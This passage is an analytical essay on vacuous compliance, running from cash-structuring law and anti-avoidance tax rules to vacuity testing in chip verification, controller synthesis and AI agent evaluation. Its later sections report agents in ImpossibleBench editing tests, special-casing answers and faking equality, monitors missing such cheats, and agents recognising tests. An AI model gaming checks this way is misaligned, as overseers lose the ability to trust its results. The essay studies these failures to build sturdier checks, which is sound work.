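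Two years later, Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a casino in Reno, Nevada. He came back with $100,000 in cash, and an official told him that the casino would have to report any cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee, and he went from bank to bank buying checks for less than $10,000 each (U.S. Supreme Court, *Ratzlaf v. United States*, 1994).

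At some banks, Ratzlaf and his wife tried to buy one check each, and the staff told them that the bank would have to file a report. Those banks added related purchases together, but they didn't count purchases made elsewhere, so he could still avoid a report by using several banks.

A jury convicted him, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. Because the law punished people who broke it "willfully", the majority decided that prosecutors had to prove he knew structuring was illegal, not just that he knew about the reports and tried to avoid them.

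The majority relied mainly on the wording of the law. The offence already required a purpose of evading the report, so "willfully" would have added nothing if it meant only that. Appeals courts had also read "willfully" in related provisions to require a purpose to disobey the law.

The majority said that people split up cash for many reasons, rejecting the government's argument that ordinary people don't do so innocently. A shopkeeper might deposit $9,500 twice a week to reduce her chance of a tax audit. Others might fear that a report would attract burglars, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. Some splitting is plainly legal. In 1873 the Court said that a person was within his rights to avoid a two-cent tax on checks of $20 or more by writing two $10 checks instead. At the time of Ratzlaf's case, taxpayers could give someone $10,000 on December 31 and another $10,000 the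 next day to stay within the yearly gift allowance.

The dissenting judges replied that anyone who splits tens of thousands of dollars to avoid a report must already know that the law regulates cash. They saw no reason to depart from the usual rule that ignorance of the law is not a defence.

Prosecutors had to drop many pending cases because investigators had not collected evidence of what the defendants knew about the law. Congress removed the word "willfully" from the offence eight months later. Under the current U.S. Code, prosecutors must prove only that the purpose was to evade the report. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

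The new standard made convictions easier, but it also affected many people whom Congress probably did not have in mind. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), from the inspector general who oversees the US tax authority, examined 278 structuring investigations in which the source of the money was known. In 91% of them, the owner had earned it legally. The owners included jewellers, restaurants and petrol stations.

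These people may still have broken the law, since structuring is an offence even when the money was earned legally. But investigators mostly relied on the pattern of deposits to seize the money, often without questioning the owner first. In 54 cases the owner gave a reasonable explanation, and in most of those TIGTA found no evidence that anyone had checked it. When officials infer purpose from the pattern alone, they are in effect enforcing a second, unpublished threshold.

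In October 2014 the IRS, the US tax authority, stopped seizing money in cases that involved only legal earnings, unless the circumstances were exceptional. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reported in September that the US Treasury was considering higher reporting thresholds and might take into account how long a bank had known a customer. A higher threshold would spare many shopkeepers, but people with larger sums would still have the same reason to split them.

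### General anti-avoidance rules

Laws against structuring cover only the splitting of transactions to stay below a reporting threshold. In tax, where new schemes appear constantly, many countries also have a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the authorities deny the tax benefits of a scheme that follows the letter of the law but defeats its purpose.

The United Kingdom's 2013 rule against abusive tax schemes applies when nobody could reasonably regard a scheme as reasonable. The United States wrote a similar test, called the economic substance doctrine, into its tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving that tax.

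The first half of the American test doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. It comes close to a test for vacuous compliance because it compares what changed in the accounts with what changed in the world. The British universities that sold their boilers would probably fail a test like this, since the boilers stayed in the basement and heated the same rooms as before.

These rules make the law less predictable. A taxpayer may not know whether a scheme is acceptable until a court rules years later, and honest businesses may avoid sensible arrangements that look suspicious. Some uncertainty is useful because it makes schemes riskier to sell. But uncertainty is hard to justify when the penalty is prison, and the majority in Ratzlaf's case said it would have resolved any ambiguity in the law in his favour.

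### Which design suits which rule?

If a regulator can see every position, it should limit net exposure. The agent then can't evade the limit through uncounted positions, and hedges that work still reduce its measured exposure. A bank supervisor comes fairly close to seeing every position, but it relies on a model of which positions offset each other, so it should also limit gross exposure. A company's board sees much less, because an executive can trade through any broker. A ban on anything that has the effect of a hedge is more practical for a board, though it relies partly on the executive's honesty.

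The best defence against splitting depends on how harm grows with size. Pollution often does about as much harm per tonne whether it comes from one factory or four, so a charge per tonne works well and makes splitting pointless. But ten weak AI models aren't equivalent to a strong one, so a threshold makes sense for AI, as long as the law adds up everything that went into the model. A duty triggered by the developer's size also helps when the parts are hard to trace inside one company, but it doesn't cover a small company that modifies somebody else's model.

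Denying credit for good actions is right when they can't undo bad ones. A safe answer to one user doesn't help another who received a dangerous one, so denying a language model credit for safe answers removes no useful incentive to repair harm. But an agent that works on files or calendars can often restore what it changed, and a program can check the restored file against a saved copy. Partial credit for repair seems reasonable there, provided the agent can't tamper with the copy.

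A standard based on purpose is a good backup for a clear threshold but a poor replacement for one. It should work better when applied to AI developers than it has with bank customers. Few companies can train a frontier model, and splitting a training run takes months of planning by many people, who leave records of why they did it. A regulator could read those records instead of guessing the purpose from a pattern.

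However, a training algorithm has no purpose for a court to establish. If it produces an agent that puts a vase back on a conveyor belt, we can only check whether the move reduced the penalty without reducing the harm. Rules for AI agents can therefore borrow the part of the economic substance test that examines a transaction's effects, but not the part that examines its purpose.

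## How can a constraint be tested for vacuous compliance?

Engineers who verify computer chips ran into a version of this problem in the 1990s. They write each requirement as a logical formula, and a program called a model checker checks whether the chip's design satisfies the formula in every possible run. When a design passes, the engineers still have to find out whether it passed for the right reason.

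### Requests that never arrive

*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) uses the standard example of a requirement that every request be followed by an acknowledgment. A design that never produces a request passes, because the formula only restricts what happens after a request.

Beer and colleagues at IBM's laboratory in Haifa tested for vacuous compliance by replacing part of the formula and running the model checker again. Suppose the formula requires an acknowledgment after every request, and the engineer replaces "an acknowledgment" with "something impossible". A design that produces requests now fails, because nothing impossible can follow them, but a design that never produces requests still passes. That second pass shows that the acknowledgment had no effect on the design's first result.

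In 1997 Beer's group reported that about 20% of specifications typically pass vacuously when engineers first verify a new hardware design, and that these passes always revealed a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the chip's surroundings. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, reports that later studies found engineers don't regard every vacuous pass as a problem. For example, if a manufacturer has switched off a feature in the cheaper version of a chip, the requirements for that feature ought to pass vacuously.

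Beer's method covered a limited class of formulas, and Kupferman and Vardi extended it to a much wider one. Under their rule, as summarised in *LASA* (Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues, 2025), a part of the formula has no effect if replacing it with "true" gives the design the same verdict as replacing it with "false". Kupferman and Vardi also showed how to generate an "interesting witness", a run in which the whole formula matters, such as one where a request arrives and an acknowledgment follows. A witness is evidence that a pass is not vacuous.

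The result of a vacuity test shouldn't depend on irrelevant details. Under Beer's definition, however, adding an unrelated variable to the model can change the formula "if p is true now, it will remain true in the next state" from vacuous to non-vacuous. Gurfinkel and Chechik, who discuss this example, propose a definition that avoids the problem, though in general it takes much more computation to check.

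Some requirements are vacuous for every system. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked people who knew temporal logic to formalise some requirements. One required a vehicle's speed to go over 100 at some time in the first 30 seconds and stay there for 20 seconds. A participant wrote, in effect, "at some time in the first 30 seconds, *if* the speed is over 100, then it stays over 100 for 20 seconds". No car can fail this version. A car that is at 100 or below at any moment in those 30 seconds, such as a parked car, passes because the "if" condition is false at that moment. A car that is over 100 for the whole 30 seconds passes because it stays over 100 for the required 20. Dokhanchi and colleagues built a tool that finds such errors from the formula alone, and another that looks for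 vacuous passes in records of how a system behaved.

Language models make the same sort of mistake. Ankireddy and colleagues found that existing methods for writing chip security requirements with language models often produced vacuous ones, so they added a check that discards these.

A chip that passes because nobody sends it a request isn't at fault, unlike a system that stops the requests itself. For example, a helpdesk agent that must answer every message within an hour could comply by closing the inbox.

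### Controllers that break the assumption

Reactive synthesis software writes controllers automatically. The designer supplies a formula, "if the assumption holds, then the guarantee holds", and the software searches for a controller that always makes the formula true. The formula is also true whenever the assumption is false, so a controller can satisfy the formula by making the assumption false.

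Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare vacuous compliance to a coach who promises to win a match provided that no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by injuring a player. In their technical example, the assumption is that users make requests forever but never repeat one before it is granted, and the controller guarantees to grant each request at the next step. The controller can comply by granting nothing, because after the first request the users must either repeat it too early or stop asking, and both break the assumption.

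A common repair requires the controller to keep its guarantee until the users break a rule about what they may do at each step. This rules out the controller in the example, which breaks its guarantee before the users break their rule. But if the guarantee is only to grant each request *eventually*, the controller never breaks it at a particular moment, so the trick works again.

Vacuous compliance happens with real tools. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes two robots in a small maze. The first must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners, on the assumption that the second keeps visiting the other two. The synthesis tool slugs produced a strategy in which the first robot waits for the second to move up, then parks in the lower left corner forever. The second robot can't reach that corner any more, so the assumption fails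 and the first robot no longer has to visit its own corners.

Majumdar and colleagues fixed this by requiring that, at every point in a run, the second robot could still satisfy the assumption. As problems get larger, their algorithm still takes about as long as the usual one. They also point out that one run can't show whether a controller meets the new requirement. If the log shows that the second robot never reached its corner, it may have been blocked or may just have stayed away. An auditor needs to know what else could have happened, and baselines create the same difficulty for impact penalties.

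A designer can test for such loopholes by giving the controller an impossible goal, removing its other duties, and using the software to check whether it can still satisfy its specification. If it can, it must be doing so by breaking the assumption. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) run this test in *Realizability Is Not Enough* on the specifications they use to generate controllers for robots, including a small drone. They also inspect each finished controller, because some that satisfied their formulas entered cycles from which the robot could never reach its goal. Their software will not install a controller with a confirmed fault of this kind.

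### Coding tasks with no honest solution

An impossible goal can test a language model too. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and altered the tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. In one task, the correct answer to a test case is 2, but the altered test expects 3. The researchers told the agents to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so an agent could pass only by cheating.

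Zhong and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 349 tasks from SWE-bench, in which agents fix real software. It cheated on 76% of them when one expected value in the tests was wrong, and on 54% when the tests contained both the right value and a wrong one. It cheated on only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems with one wrong value. All eight models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may be quite different for current models.

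The agents cheated in four ways:

- They edited the tests.
- They wrote code that recognised a test and returned whatever it expected.
- They counted how often the test had called a function, and changed the answer on later calls.
- They redefined what "equal" meant. GPT-5 once created an object that counted as equal to any piece of text, so it matched two different expected values.

Editing the tests openly violated the instructions. The other methods are closer to vacuous compliance, because the tests are unchanged and pass, but the software is still wrong.

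On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time when given loose instructions and 1% when told to stop and report flawed tests. On SWE-bench, similar instructions only lowered the rate from 66% to 54%. Letting agents end the task and ask for a human lowered it further, to 9%, though this had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests almost eliminated successful cheating, but agents then solved fewer ordinary tasks.

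Zhong and colleagues then asked two Claude models to find the cheats by reading the agents' transcripts. The models caught 86–89% of the cheats on the short problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one case, the agent justified the wrong behaviour as "backward compatibility", and the model monitoring it accepted this.

These rates measure how often an agent cheats when it has no honest way to pass, not how often it cheats on ordinary tasks, where an honest solution may be easier than cheating.

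### Checks that pass when the work is gone

Zhong and colleagues tested agents against checks known to be wrong, whereas Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested the checks in *Bounded Loops*. They maintain a catalogue of 69 automated tasks in which an AI agent does some work and a separate check determines whether the work is finished. They call a check vacuous if it passes when the work is missing or empty.

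One task was to repair a set of accounts. The check required total debits to equal total credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty set of accounts meets both conditions, because both totals are zero and there are no transactions without a category. An agent could therefore pass by deleting everything. The instructions forbade deleting rows, but nothing enforced this.

Another check was supposed to catch invented legal citations. It searched a document for citations to any law reports on a list of known ones, then verified each citation it found. The invented case *Smith v. Jones, 500 F.3d 100* passed because the list didn't include F.3d, so the search never found the citation.

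Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 faults in checks that had already passed review. They describe all of them as vacuous, but their breakdown is more varied:

| Fault | Number |
|---|---|
| Accepted bad work | 20 |
| Still accepted bad work after a partial fix | 14 |
| Reported that it couldn't run when it should have rejected the work | 11 |
| Rejected good work | 2 |

The third fault also distorted the statistics. In one round of 233 test cases, 84 ended with a check reporting that it couldn't run. These cases dropped out of the calculation, so the checks seemed never to accept bad work.

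The main repair is to have the check require that the work exists before judging it. The accounts check now has a list of the original transactions and fails if any is missing. Deciding what to require takes some judgement, because a check that requires too much will reject legitimate changes.

After the repairs, the checks accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspected this result was too good, because they had used the same kinds of damage to find the faults. They froze the checks and tested them on new kinds of damage. Most of the old damage had erased whole files. The new damage kept the structure but removed the content, leaving, for instance, a contract with all its headings and no clauses.

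The checks accepted 14 of 60 such cases, or 23.3%. The first count, 21 of 67, included seven damaged files that in fact met their requirements. One requirement was that some test programs contain no fixed waiting times, and emptying the programs had removed them.

The zero was a sound result for the old kinds of damage, but it didn't measure new ones. The 23.3% also covers only the kinds of damage tested, and it comes from a small sample of one team's checks. The increase from zero to 23.3% is more informative than either number. A designer who repairs a rule until it passes one set of tests needs a different set to find out whether the repair worked.

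Requiring the work to exist doesn't help if the agent controls the value that the check reads, as GPT-5 did with its object that was equal to everything. Bhardwaj and colleagues found a similar fault in their own software, which required a written reason for every pass. The software used the reason's own code to decide whether it was blank, so a blank reason with altered code got through. The remedy is for the check to get the value in a way the agent can't influence.

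### Four tests for any constraint

All these methods make a change whose effect on the harm is known, then look at whether the verdict changes as it should. The same can be done for any rule that limits a measured quantity:

1. **Add a cancelling pair.** Add a second action that offsets the first in the accounts but leaves the harm as it was. If the measured quantity falls, the rule permits offsetting. If the rule requires a position, add its opposite and see whether the rule still treats the requirement as met.
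2. **Split and merge.** Divide the activity into parts, then combine it with something else. The verdict should change only if the harm does.
3. **Delete the object of the rule.** Remove whatever the rule examines. The rule should then fail or report an error.
4. **Search for the most harmful compliant plan.** Look for the greatest harm an agent could do within the rule, and for the plan it would choose if it only wanted to comply cheaply.

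Suppose an AI agent looks after a clinic's file of 100 patient records, 40 of which list the wrong allergies. A new rule allows at most 10% of the records to be wrong in any file with more than 20 records. The agent is scored on complying at the lowest cost. It costs $2 to correct a record, 1 cent to copy one, 10 cents to move one to another file, and 1 cent to delete the whole file. Harm is measured by the number of patients without a correct record.

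| What the agent does | Share of records wrong | Passes? | Cost | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40/100 = 40% | no | $0 | 40 |
| Adds 300 copies of correct records | 40/400 = 10% | yes | $3 | 40 |
| Moves 34 wrong records into two small files | 6/66 = 9.1% | yes | $3.40 | 40 |
| Deletes the file | none | yes | $0.01 | 100 |
| Corrects 30 records | 10/100 = 10% | yes | $60 | 10 |

The rule fails every test. Deleting the file is both the cheapest way to comply and the most harmful, so the share of harm reduction delivered is

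(40 − 100) / (40 − 10) = −2

The rule has done twice as much damage as the good it was meant to do. The clinic can now repair it one step at a time.

| Rule | Cheapest way to comply | Harm | Share delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | delete the file | 100 | −2 |
| Every patient must also have a record | copy correct records | 40 | 0 |
| Each patient also counts only once | use small files | 40 | 0 |
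| All the clinic's files also count together | correct 30 records | 10 | 1 |

The second repair achieves nothing by itself, because the agent switches to another trick that costs only 40 cents more. The clinic should therefore rerun all the tests after each repair. It should also test whether the agent can comply by merging files. If the agent could combine this file with 300 accurate records from another clinic, the error rate would again fall to 10%, so the final rule must apply to the total across this clinic's files only.

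So far every error has counted equally. Suppose ten of the 40 are missing penicillin allergies, each ten times as harmful as an ordinary error, and that these cost $5 to correct because somebody has to phone the patient. The harm with no rule is then 30 + 10 × 10 = 130. The clinic hoped the agent would correct all ten and 20 of the others, leaving a harm of 10. It would be cheaper to correct the 30 ordinary errors and leave the penicillin ones, for a harm of 100. The share delivered is

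(130 − 100) / (130 − 10) = 25%

Copying, splitting and deleting don't reveal this fault, because the agent's 30 corrections are genuine. Only the search for harmful plans that satisfy the constraint reveals it. The clinic could then give each penicillin error ten times the weight, or allow no penicillin errors.

A computer can test every plan in an example this small. For real tasks, the designer can ask people or other AI agents to look for bad plans that pass. Bhardwaj and colleagues showed five AI agents the stated purpose of a task but not the check, and asked for work that met the requirement's wording while defeating its intent. The agents' 38 attempts exposed 16 faults. In one, a contract kept a required heading but the text beneath it cancelled the obligation. In another, an agent split a password in two so that a scanner for exposed passwords didn't detect it.

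A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than one that finds a fault, because the searchers may not have been clever enough. Either kind of search also requires a way to estimate harm that doesn't rely on the rule's own measure.

### What a shadow price shows

A rule's shadow price is the amount an agent would gain if the limit were loosened by one unit. It is the λ that appears when an agent maximises

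u(x) − λ(g(x) − c)

over all plans x, where u is the agent's benefit, g the measured quantity and c the limit. If the plan that solves the constrained problem also maximises this expression with λ = 0, it maximises u(x) by itself. The agent is then doing as well as it could with no rule at all, so the rule doesn't bind.

Tracking the Lagrange multiplier λ during training can expose a constraint that has stopped working. In an experiment by Peng and colleagues, a model's average cost was already below zero, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. An ordinary Lagrangian method would have lowered λ towards zero in this case, and a developer who saw that would know that the constraint was no longer making the model safer.

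A positive price shows only that complying costs the agent something. Suppose the clinic's agent can still copy records, and the clinic loosens the limit from 10% to 11%. The agent now needs 264 copies instead of 300 and saves 36 cents, so the price is positive even though the rule still achieves nothing.

It helps to compare the shadow price with the cost of actually reducing the harm. Correcting one record costs $2, so a shadow price of 36 cents suggests that the agent has found a cheaper way to comply. But a high shadow price doesn't prove that the harm has fallen. When the factory in the last section pays $3 to divert each unit of waste, the shadow price is $3, but the rule achieves nothing if the uncounted pipe is twice as harmful as the chimney.

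Estimating a price by loosening the limit slightly can also mislead. With the clinic's fully repaired rule, raising the limit from 10% to 10.5% saves the agent nothing, because it still can't leave an eleventh record wrong. The estimated price is zero, although the rule costs $60. For a zero price to prove that the rule doesn't bind, λ = 0 must work for the whole problem, as in the formula above.

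### Rules already in force

Once a rule is in force, regulators can check the data for signs of evasion. If people are avoiding a threshold, there will often be more cases than expected just below it and fewer than expected above it, a pattern called bunching.

To measure bunching below a threshold, an analyst estimates how many cases there would be on each side without the threshold, usually by fitting a smooth curve to the data further away. Suppose the curve predicts 460 cash deposits between $9,000 and $10,000 and 1,000 above $10,000, but a bank receives 660 and 900. There are 200 extra deposits below the threshold and 100 missing above it. If customers had only deposited a little less, each missing deposit would have produced one extra deposit. Two extra deposits for each missing one suggests that customers were splitting their deposits.

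Bunching can have innocent causes. People like round numbers, and some may deposit $9,000 because that's what they have. Comparing the data with a period before the rule, or with a country that has a different threshold, helps distinguish these causes from evasion. Evasion can also occur without bunching, since a customer could split $18,000 into six deposits of $3,000. For AI training runs, there are too few large models for a small excess below the threshold to be strong evidence of evasion.

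A more direct method compares the harm under the rule with an estimate of what it would have been otherwise, as Calel and colleagues did when they matched wind farms that earned carbon credits with similar farms that didn't. Suppose the clinic's original rule applies to some clinics and not to others, and that all of them start with 40 wrong records per 100 patients. A year later, the covered clinics report an error rate of 10%. Independent interviews with patients find that 34 per 100 still have no correct record there, compared with 36 per 100 at the other clinics. If the covered clinics would have improved as much as the others anyway, the share delivered is

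(36 − 34) / (36 − 10) = 8%

The reported figures would have suggested complete success. But the estimate depends on the two groups being similar. If the clinics had volunteered for the rule, they might already have been improving faster than the other group, and even the 8% could be too high.

### Agents that recognise tests

A simple check works the same way whether or not it is being tested, so copying records or emptying a file shows exactly what it will accept. A language model can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use and behave differently. If an agent cheated in 40% of real cases where it had the chance, but recognised three quarters of the tests and always behaved well in those, the tests would show a cheating rate of 10%.

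Impossible tasks may be especially easy to recognise because each contains a contradiction. GPT-5 cheated less when the tests contradicted each other than when a single value was wrong. It may have behaved better because the problem was more obvious, but contradictory tests are also harder to cheat on.

Designers can make tests harder for agents to recognize by basing them on real work and changing as little as possible. It also makes sense to examine the rule before testing the agent. If a check accepts an empty file, the designer should fix the check without waiting to see whether an agent would exploit it.

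The best safeguard is to measure the harm itself after the agent has finished. The clinic could phone ten patients chosen at random from its appointment book, which the agent can't edit. If 40 of its 100 patients still had wrong records, the chance of missing all of them would be less than 1%, whether or not the agent had recognised any tests. This works far less well for rare harms. If only one patient in 1,000 had a wrong record, ten calls would have a 1% chance of reaching that patient. Measuring afterwards is also no use when a harm is so severe that it must not happen even once. In that case, the designer has to rely on finding the harmful plans in advance.
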